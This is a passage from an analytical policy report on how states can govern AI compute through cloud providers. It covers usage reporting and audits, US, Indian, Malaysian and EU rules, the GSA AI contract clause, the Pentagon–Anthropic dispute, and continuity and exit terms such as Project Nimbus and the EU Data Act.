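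Governments already use private firms to enforce rules on their customers. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and act against suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers and sometimes refuse to board them. A cloud provider would similarly secure its data centres, keep usage records, check customers' declarations and cut off customers who broke the rules.

If a customer declared that it was training several small models, but the provider's records showed 30,000 chips running a single synchronized job for three months, the provider would ask for an explanation. If unconvinced, it would refer the case to the regulator. The government would not need to hear about customers whose declarations matched the records, so the scheme would be much less intrusive than a monthly report on every customer.

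The argument depends on the provider being independent of the customer, which is often not the case among the largest companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues concede that such arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. They also say that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies. Providers are therefore likely to be least reliable where the largest training runs take place, and a state would need its own inspectors there.

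### Audits twice a year

Avellar and Grunewald turned the record-keeping part of this idea into a procedure in 2026. In their "compute provisioning audit," a cloud provider gathers its allocation logs and billing records for each customer and applies the formula above. It adds up the customer's jobs, checks the total against the chip-hours it billed, and sends the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Because the procedure is fairly intrusive, they would limit it to customers above a set number of chip-hours per quarter in places with a high risk of misuse.

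The two researchers rate the method "medium" for effectiveness, which in their scheme means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can evade it. They class it as novel and relatively invasive. These ratings are their own judgement, as nobody has tested the method.

The cloud provider performs every step of the procedure, so calling it an audit is generous. An auditor who received the file could check that the hours agreed with the bills, but the provider would have prepared both. Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the company that supplies the documents. The accreditation system for auditors does not exist yet. The proposal would be stronger if the auditor sampled customers and pulled their logs directly from the provider's systems.

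The reports can also arrive too late to stop a training run. A 90-day run that starts on 1 January finishes around the end of March, but the report for that half-year would reach BIS in July at the earliest. It could still support a penalty. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may need so little compute that they fall below any threshold.

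### The lapsed American plans

The United States tried to require reporting before either proposal had been tested. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and the Commerce Department drafted two rules under it.

The January 2024 rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. Providers would also have had to tell the department about any deal they knew of that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The National Law Review lists the information a provider would have had to collect, including the customer's address, telephone number and source of payment, and the internet address and time of each log-in.

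The second rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, put the duty on AI developers and owners of computing clusters. A US company would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. It would also have had to report any cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal links. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS about security and safety tests. The department expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year.

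Together the two rules would have covered most large training runs. Providers would have reported on their foreign customers, and American developers would have reported on themselves. The government would therefore rarely have had two independent accounts of the same run to compare, although such comparison is the main attraction of using an intermediary.

Neither rule took effect. Digital Policy Alert's timeline for the January rule ends with the close of public comments on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. The identity checks rested on a separate order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term,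 but the department did not complete that rule either.

A new export control rule on remote access revived part of the idea in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The duty now attaches to the chips, so it can bind a data centre in Johor that the 2024 rules would have reached only if it resold an American provider's service.

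### India's subsidy and Malaysia's disclosure law

India's government has a reason to count chip-hours because it helps pay for some of them. Its AI mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, lets start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from approved private providers and covers up to 40% of the cost for eligible users.

A subsidy of this kind gives the provider a reason to overstate hours, whereas a reporting threshold gives it a reason to understate them. The user's share of the bill offers some protection, since users have a reason to object to hours they never had, but the two can collude. If they invent 1,000 hours at 100 rupees each, the state pays 40,000 rupees and the user pays 60,000. The provider can then quietly refund the user and split the state's 40,000 with them. A usage statement signed by both parties would not expose this. The state would need to check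 the provider's machine logs against the user's log-ins and the power those servers drew. Even then it would know only that somebody had used the chips, not that the start-up had used them for the project in its application.

Malaysia's planned law responds to a different concern, the re-export of chips. When the trade minister, Johari, announced it on 12 November, he told reporters that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. Operators would have to disclose their chip imports, electricity use and locations, and the large cloud companies behind them. The Vanguard USA reports that the government had approved 117 data centre projects by the time of the announcement, of which 55 were running.

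An import count alone cannot detect this trick, because a chip that leaves the country a month later stays in the total. The electricity figures could help, but they allow only a rough estimate of the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of the newer B200 as 1,000 watts, so 7 megawatts of chip power could mean 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. Real chips often draw less than their rating, and cooling and other equipment make the estimate less exact. But a site that has declared 10,000 H100s and draws half a megawatt is plainly not running them, though they could be in boxes awaiting installation. Malaysia will also bill operators for all the power they reserve, used or not, which makes it costlier to book capacity as cover for chips going elsewhere. Johari did not say whether operators would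 have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors, and without either the state would have trouble proving that a chip had gone.

The planned law also has to reach companies other than the building's operator. Speedmatrix, which Washington has since blacklisted along with Megaspeed, was a tenant that brought its own servers and chips, as the trade ministry explained in *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, so the operator may never have seen an invoice for them. A duty on operators would have to be passed down to tenants, or the law would need a separate duty on whoever imports the hardware. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes Johari telling parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of buyers.

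Chip counts and power figures would not reveal who uses the machines from abroad, the subject of the new American rule. The ministry says it will also collect customer information on an ongoing basis under the new requirements. Until parliament passes the bill, operators can still cite their confidentiality agreements.

### Privacy, trade secrets and split workloads

Privacy was a prominent complaint against the American rule of January 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the rule would cover everyday products such as cloud storage and blogging platforms, and that providers would have to collect more personal data to verify customers. Because providers faced large fines and possible criminal penalties for mistakes, they would have had a strong incentive to collect too much. This objection is strong against a rule that covers all foreign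 customers, but much weaker against a duty that begins at several thousand chips, where nearly every customer is a company.

Foreign customers also worry about what the government receiving the reports might do with them. Heim and colleagues mention China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and a US surveillance order that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They suggest that a provider could report to the customer's home government, which would pass on an agreed part to Washington. That would work among allies, but not for a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because Beijing may share the company's interest in secrecy.

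The trade-secret objection applies even to reports that contain no code or data. From monthly chip-hours, a rival could tell when a developer started and stopped a large training run and roughly how large it was. BIS would have kept the quarterly reports it collected confidential under the Defense Production Act, the wartime-industry law behind the September rule, but such a file is an obvious target for hackers. A state can reduce the harm by accepting ranges instead of exact figures and leaving the detailed logs with the provider until it has a reason to ask for them.

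The hardest problem is customers who split their work across providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes this kind of evasion harder. If a state sets the threshold just above the compute used to train today's largest models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each. Few providers have that much capacity, and splitting a training run across many sites makes it less efficient.

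This reasoning holds for a run ten times the threshold, but not for one only twice the threshold. A developer could use 30,000 chips at one provider for 90 days at 40% utilisation, save the half-trained model, and continue at another provider for 90 more. The total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but each provider would have supplied less than 10²⁶. Since the two stages run one after the other, slow links between the sites would not slow the training.

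Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a customer attracts attention for renting a cluster that could cross the threshold if it ran for long enough. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform on which providers would share information about customers, like the one banks use against fraud, but competitors who exchange customer lists may face antitrust problems. The state could instead add up each customer's use itself if every provider reported customers above, say, a tenth of the threshold and used the same identifier for each company and its owners. The reports would then cover more customers, and the accuracy of the totals would depend on the identity checks.

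## Safety conditions and limits on use

Even complete usage reports would show a state only who had used how much compute. To reduce the danger from that computing, the state needs safety conditions. A supplier can carry out some of these itself but can only promise others.

Suppose a state leases land to a data centre company and writes three conditions into the lease. The company must keep intruders away from the servers. A public laboratory must test every large AI model trained on the site before the model is released. Nobody may use the site to develop biological weapons.

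The company can meet the security condition itself, because it hires the guards, controls the doors and cabling, and decides who may log in to its management software. An inspector can check all of this. But if the company supplies only space and power, its tenant runs the servers and has to keep their software secure.

The company cannot test the models because they belong to its customers, and it may not know when a training run has produced one. The most it can do is promise to rent only to developers that have agreed to testing, and to cut off any that break the agreement. It can put the weapons ban into its terms of service and close the account of a customer that breaks it, but it would first have to detect the violation, and it normally does not see customers' code or data.

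The state could still insist that the company answer for all three, since contract law lets a party guarantee something that depends on somebody else. If a customer then breaks the ban, the state gets compensation from the company, but the weapon may already exist. A company that understands its liability will charge for the risk, refuse the term, or promise only to use "best efforts".

### Testing as the price of a site

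The United States briefly made testing a condition of access to federal land. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites where private companies could build "frontier" AI data centres, which can produce models that roughly match or surpass the best of their time. The departments were to invite proposals by the end of March and choose the winning ones by the end of June, so that the centres could be running by the end of 2027.

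The developers had to pay all the costs and bring enough new clean power to match what the centres used. They also had to follow federal guidelines on physical, cyber and supply-chain security, which covered buildings, equipment and model weights. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developers also had to work with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, so that it could evaluate models developed on the sites for risks to national security.

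Because the tests were tied to the site, the duty could cover every model trained there, whoever owned it. But if the leaseholder was a data centre company renting to an AI developer, it would have needed a contract term passing the duty on to the developer, the only party able to hand over the model. The order also set no pass mark for the tests. A developer that disliked them could train its models on private land, so the condition's influence depended on how much developers wanted the site, though a site with power was very attractive when grid connections were scarce.

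Nobody signed a lease on these terms. On 23 July 2025 President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14318, which aims to speed up permits for data centres and offers federal land for them. The next day the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. When it invited proposals that autumn, it asked companies to pay for construction, operation and decommissioning, and to arrange their own grid connections. It said it would judge them on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for meeting regulatory requirements. None of these criteria concerns the models that customers will train there. Some security duties probably survive, since all four are nuclear sites with their own rules on access.

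Testing did not depend on the order, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements in August 2024 that let the institute test their models before and after release. Those agreements apply to the companies that have the models, but they are voluntary, whereas a lease condition would have been mandatory.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for limits on use and the Pentagon refused them. Anthropic supplies models, not compute, but the dispute matters for compute because cloud providers also have acceptable-use policies and can cut customers off. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were reaching federal agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for FedRAMP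 accreditation.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with personal data the government can already legally obtain. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but that a vendor could not dictate how the military used what it bought. It demanded that Anthropic allow use for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work and is normally associated with foreign sabotage.

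Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rests on technical knowledge that the customer lacks, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing will fail. Its limit on surveillance was a political judgement, and the Pentagon can reasonably reply that elected officials and courts should set such limits, and that the same limits should apply whichever company's model an analyst uses. That reply is weaker if the law permits what most people would call mass surveillance, because requiring use to be lawful would then exclude very little. Even if the Pentagon was right to refuse the limits, it could have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk.

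The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In mid-November the ruling still stood.

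A government lawyer could make much the same argument about a cloud provider, which cannot change how a customer's model behaves but can shut the model down within minutes. Yet a state that wants suppliers to enforce safety conditions on other customers depends on this same power.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The GSA, which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, released a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026. The release came shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The GSA revised the draft in June and issued the final clause, 552.239-7001, on 28 September, effective 19 October. The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a large language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data.

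| | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government use | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order | A licence to use the model, apparently still limited as in June |
| Supplier refusals | System must not refuse because of the supplier's discretionary policies | Ban removed | Ban apparently still absent; government may suspend use at any time |
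| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four supply-chain roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do listed AI tasks and handle government data |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | 72 hours, for incidents that affect the model and may affect government data |

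GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required of every AI contractor roughly what the Pentagon had asked of Anthropic. The government would have received an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request on the basis of the supplier's own discretionary policies, but no one would have had to retrain the model or alter its weights.

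That last qualification would have made the agency's success depend on where a supplier had built its safeguards. Some refusals come from a separate filter that blocks certain requests, and a supplier can switch a filter off. Others come from the model's training, and the draft did not cover those. A supplier that expected such a clause would therefore have had a reason to train its safeguards into the model.

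Both provisions disappeared in June. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Under that wording, a safeguard that ships with the commercial product is arguably part of what the government has bought. But the June text was stricter on political neutrality. Contractors had to "ensure" that a model was truthful and free of ideological dogma, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record each time a model declined a relevant government query, in case they later had to defend themselves.

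The final text replaced the neutrality duty with "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Neither FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* nor Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals returned. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, and the final clause lets it suspend use at any time. An agency can therefore stop using a model that keeps refusing requests, although it cannot force the supplier to change the model.

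The clause also contains a testing condition that works better than the one in Biden's order. The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and needs only access to a service it already uses. The contractor must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. The tests cover only the system the government buys, not other models the developer trains. They also cover "unsolicited ideological content", which is undefined, so contractors would struggle to prepare for them. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that nobody can tell what the phrase means.

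### Responsibility for other companies' models

The most persistent complaint about the clause was that it held contractors responsible for things they could not do. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool relies on a large AI provider's model, which the company uses under click-through terms it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for the provider's compliance with every provision.

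The June revision divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each its own duties to pass down. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these duties reached companies that might not be party to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues add that some providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

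The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents sellers to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that contractors that only integrate or use a model cannot guarantee its neutrality, stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider disclose the model's intermediate steps. One paragraph of the clause would have required a contractor to certify, within 30 days of the award, whether anybody had configured the model to comply with foreign laws. Providers typically don't share this information with their customers. The trade association argued that putting the clause above all commercial terms would make contractors liable for lacking the information without helping them get it.

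The association asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose providers refuse to cooperate, and for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts". GSA partly agreed. Contractors must now use best efforts to vet and oversee their AI subcontractors, and can show this with the subcontractors' written statements and existing audit or FedRAMP material. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the disclosure about foreign modifications now follows "due diligence". GSA also capped what a contractor may owe for decommissioning a system after termination for cause at 25% of the order's value.

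These changes make the clause easier to sign but give the government weaker evidence, since a subcontractor's written statement verifies far less than an inspection would. Legal 500 still warns that contractors may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when they do not control the model, so a contractor could comply with the vetting duty and still face a dispute over its provider's mistake.

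The final clause also weakens incident reporting. The June text required a report within 72 hours of an incident at any company handling government data, even if the incident did not involve that data. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause covers only incidents that affect the contract's model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Reports filed under FedRAMP count if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time. A separate 72-hour deadline applies once the contractor actually knows of a material violation of the clause.

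However, the model's developer or host is likely to be the first company to notice an intrusion. If the host takes four days to tell the contractor, and the reporting deadline runs from the contractor's own discovery, the government could learn of the intrusion a week later without anyone missing the deadline. Legal 500 advises contractors to put reporting procedures into their supplier agreements, but this helps only those with enough bargaining power to get them.

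GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an official departure from its regulations that works as policy until formal rulemaking. Contracting officers must use it in new solicitations. The general rules reproduced in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) also let them add such changes to existing contracts, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something in return.

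### Does the clause bind the cloud provider?

Much of the GSA's AI contract clause depends on the company that hosts the model. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a subcontractor is now any supplier, at any level of the supply chain, whose work on the contract involves handling government data. This plainly includes a cloud provider that stores an agency's prompts and runs the model on them.

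The flow-down applies only if a subcontractor that meets this definition also performs AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring, as defined by the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A cloud company that offers and runs the model as a managed service very likely does some of this. A company that rents bare servers to the model's developer can argue that its customer does all of it. The distinction is a little arbitrary, since government data may pass through both companies' machines.

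The flow-down probably does not cover colocation operators and chip makers, because they normally handle no government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, and its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote in comments quoted by FedScoop that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

Where the clause does apply to a cloud provider, it imposes very little beyond security duties. The provider must keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, separate it from other customers' data, and delete it when the contract ends. Hosting and maintenance companies may access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The provider can meet all these requirements itself, and none of them limits what its other customers may compute.

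The clause also protects some of the provider's own records. It defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads or priorities. A month of detailed usage logs from a defence agency could well qualify. A usage-reporting duty would collect the same kind of information from private customers.

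### Forbidding what the provider cannot see

Suppose a state subsidises a cloud provider and writes into the grant: "The provider shall ensure that no customer uses the service to develop biological weapons." The provider could not keep this promise without reading its customers' work, which its own terms of service forbid.

The state could order a provider to read its customers' work anyway, but large customers would object. The government itself demanded the opposite in the GSA's March draft, which required suppliers to follow "eyes off" procedures. Their staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and each look had to be logged where the government could see it. A company with a valuable drug programme would want the same protection and would move to another provider if refused. Some customers could also encrypt their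 data while the chips process it, leaving the provider nothing to read.

Automated scanning would spare most customers from having staff read their jobs, but when offences are rare, most alerts would be false. Suppose a provider scans a million jobs a year, of which ten are forbidden. A scanner that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent job in every thousand would produce about 1,009 alerts. Staff would have to read about 1,000 innocent jobs to find the nine forbidden ones. A scanner that wrongly flags a tenth as many would still raise about eleven false alarms for each real one. That may be tolerable for stopping a biological weapon, but not for enforcing an ordinary rule. These figures also assume that nobody disguises a forbidden job.

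A better approach is to replace the guarantee with duties that the provider can carry out. For example:

> The supplier shall obtain from every customer that uses more than 100,000 GPU-hours a month a signed statement of what the computing is for. The supplier shall compare each statement with its billing and network records every quarter, and report any mismatch to the state within 72 hours. The supplier shall suspend a customer within 24 hours of a written order from the state.

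An auditor could check the provider's compliance with each sentence of this clause. The customer, the only party that knows the purpose, must now describe it truthfully, and a state with suitable laws can punish a false statement without proving that anyone built a weapon. But a customer can still escape detection under the clause if its lie is consistent with its records or if its dangerous work needs few chips.

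The state could also place the ban on whoever runs the model. A company that offers a model as a service receives each request in readable form, so it can filter requests automatically and train the model to refuse some of them, as Anthropic does. For biological weapons, this ban is probably more useful. It fails when a customer downloads a model with published weights and runs it on rented chips, because the developer no longer handles the requests and the cloud provider still cannot see them.

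A provider can investigate misuse without reading a customer's content, as Microsoft did in 2025. In May, the company announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, then looked again. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in September that the company had not accessed the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the reporting, including details of the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and Microsoft disabled some of its services to the unit.

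Microsoft could therefore use its own records to enforce a limit on use once journalists had told it where to look. It also needed the freedom to switch off the services, which some governments now ask their suppliers to give up.

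## Guaranteed access, continuity of service and exit

A government buys continuity of service by requiring its supplier to give up the ability to shut the service off. Cloud companies often sell this promise as "sovereign", along with a reserved share of a machine and the ability to leave with one's data. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept of digital sovereignty "regrettably vague", and the sales term has the same problem.

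A state can obtain a promise of access, continuity or exit without the other two. A ministry could reserve 4,000 chips for five years from a company that a foreign government can order to stop serving it. Another ministry's supplier might promise never to cut it off but have no free chips when the ministry wants to train a model. The Israeli intelligence unit that lost some Microsoft services in September 2025 had no effective guarantee of continuity, but according to The Guardian it had already moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre.

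### A share of somebody else's machine

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave the EU two ways to obtain a share of an AI gigafactory. It could pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part, or commit in advance to buying access time of the same value. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose to buy access time when it opened the tender in July 2026. Under its *Tender Specifications* (2026), payments begin once the site is running and has passed a technical audit, and continue for five years. National governments must at least match the EU's money.

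| | Medium projects (up to 4) | Large projects (up to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU purchase at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU purchase, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Initial split of hours between development platforms and ready-made AI services | 50/50 | 60/40 |

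The EU fixes the amount of money but not the number of hours, because each bidder proposes its own price per chip-hour. To compare bids, EuroHPC divides the price by a performance score in which an Nvidia H100 counts as 1 and a B200 as 3.2. A large project might offer B200s at €6.40 an hour with development tools and €9.60 with ready-made AI services. Weighted 60% and 40%, these prices average €7.68, or €2.40 per H100-equivalent hour. The first €400 million of EU and national money would then buy about 167 million hours, equivalent to roughly 3,800 H100s running continuously for five years. That is 9.5% of the capacity of the smallest machine allowed. At half the price, the public share would be 19%.

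The tender awards points for a low price, which pushes the share upwards, but it protects the public buyer less well if market prices fall later. Prices for the expansion phase follow a formula in which 80% of the price is adjusted for both inflation and an index of compute prices, while 20% stays fixed. If compute prices halved while general prices rose by 10%, the state would still pay 64% of the original price.

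The priority rules give public bodies only a weak guarantee of access. Public and commercial jobs share a schedule. If a public body needs a large block of chips at once, for instance to train a foundation model, the operator must provide it only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". Training on 20,000 H100 equivalents for 30 days would take 14.4 million hours, less than 9% of the hours in the example above, but it would occupy half the machine. The state would have paid for those hours but would have no right to use them all at once. The regulation promises scheduling priority to EU-funded research projects, but this rule concerns how the EU distributes its own hours, so it probably gives researchers no priority over commercial customers.

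The operator must submit an audit report on the use of the EU's computing hours by 31 January each year. A public governance body must also approve changes of control and any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise security concerns. However, large cloud companies may become anchor customers, and the services they sell from the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make such sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The operator must still screen these companies' users, which usefully limits the exemption.

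Nobody has signed an AI gigafactory contract yet. Because some states had not finished their budget procedures, the tender deadline for medium projects is now 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For large projects, EuroHPC JU's notice of 5 November kept the deadline at 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first public computing hours may not be available until 2028. Only €1 billion of the planned €5 billion in EU money is firm. In Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, industry sources doubt that enough companies want to rent chips to train their own models.

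India's AI mission subsidises rented chips and allots them to chosen users instead of buying a standing share of a machine. In 2025 it granted Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to build a language model, with a subsidy of about ₹990 million. The government put the programme's average subsidised price at about ₹65 per GPU-hour, well under one euro. Sarvam got a block of chips that it could use together, which the EU's best-efforts rule does not guarantee. But the Indian state has no claim on the machine once the subsidy ends.

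### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud and AI services. The contract is secret, but Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported its terms for The Guardian in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to The Wire's *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, they drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and spoke to people familiar with the negotiations.

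The continuity term bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they conclude that a use breaks their terms of service. If they do so anyway, they face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract. Israeli officials expected legal challenges over the use of the technology in the occupied West Bank and Gaza, and wanted to prevent the companies from withdrawing under pressure from employees, shareholders or campaigners.

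Another term requires the companies to make a coded payment to alert the Israeli government when they give its data to foreign courts or police. Arab News' *Google, Amazon agree to Israel’s ‘wink’ demand to signal foreign data access* explains that cloud companies must comply with lawful demands for customers' data and are often barred from telling the customer. Davies and Abraham reported that the company must pay within 24 hours of handing over the data, and that the sum is based on the requesting country's telephone code. It pays 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company believes that it may not reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels.

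Google told The Guardian that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality duties on lawfully binding orders. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. These replies leave open whether the companies signed the term, and the leaked contract does not prove that either ever sent a payment.

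The code is ingenious, but its legal value is doubtful. A secrecy order forbids disclosure, and paying an amount that identifies the requesting country discloses the request as clearly as a letter would. If the order mentioned only written or spoken notice, a company could argue that it had followed the wording, but a judge who learned of the code would probably be unsympathetic. The 100,000-shekel payment has the same defect, since it reveals to Israel that some country has obtained its data.

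Microsoft, by contrast, kept the right to withdraw services and used it against the Israeli intelligence unit. It disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but left the country's cybersecurity services alone. Under the Nimbus terms as reported, Google and Amazon would be in breach if they did the same. According to The Guardian's investigation, Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and refusing some Israeli demands hurt its bid. Israel seems to have obtained its unusual terms partly because it made them a condition of a large contract while several suppliers were still competing for it.

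### Leaving with the data

The EU Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. The contract may require no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help the customer move its data and applications to another provider or to its own machines, and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once, and has at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for data transfer. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them.

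These rules give AI customers enough time to move their files. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can move about one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) a day. The Israeli unit's recordings, which The Guardian put at up to 8,000 terabytes, would have taken about a week. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take less than three minutes. Only a customer with more than about 30 petabytes would run out of time at that speed.

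A customer's computing work is harder to move than its data. An operator that moves work running on 4,000 chips needs 4,000 free chips elsewhere, and the Data Act does not require anyone to have them available. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, so the operator may have few alternatives. Software tuned for Google's own AI chips also needs reworking before it runs well on Nvidia's. Under the Act, a provider of basic infrastructure must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve equivalent results elsewhere, but it does not have to develop new technology or give away trade secrets.

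Some customers also cannot take everything they use when they leave a provider. A ministry that trained its own model can export the weights. If it adapted a provider's closed model through an online service, it can take its training examples and the model's answers, but the Data Act's export rights exclude material covered by the provider's intellectual property. The ministry would then have to adapt a different model and repeat its tests.

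The ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for ending a contract early, so reserving capacity can still make it expensive to leave. A state that commits to buy compute for five years in return for a discount may have to pay for the remaining three if it leaves after two. It could negotiate a right to resell the unused hours, or a penalty that falls as the equipment ages.

Public bodies may soon have a duty, as well as a right, to leave a cloud provider. According to Ruohonen and colleagues, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would require public bodies to assess the risks of their cloud services and to move within twelve months if they found the risk undue. The researchers doubt that anybody can estimate migration times robustly. It is sensible that this limit is far longer than the Data Act's 30 days, because the provider only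 has to release the data, while the customer has to rebuild everything that used it.

### When a foreign government gives the order

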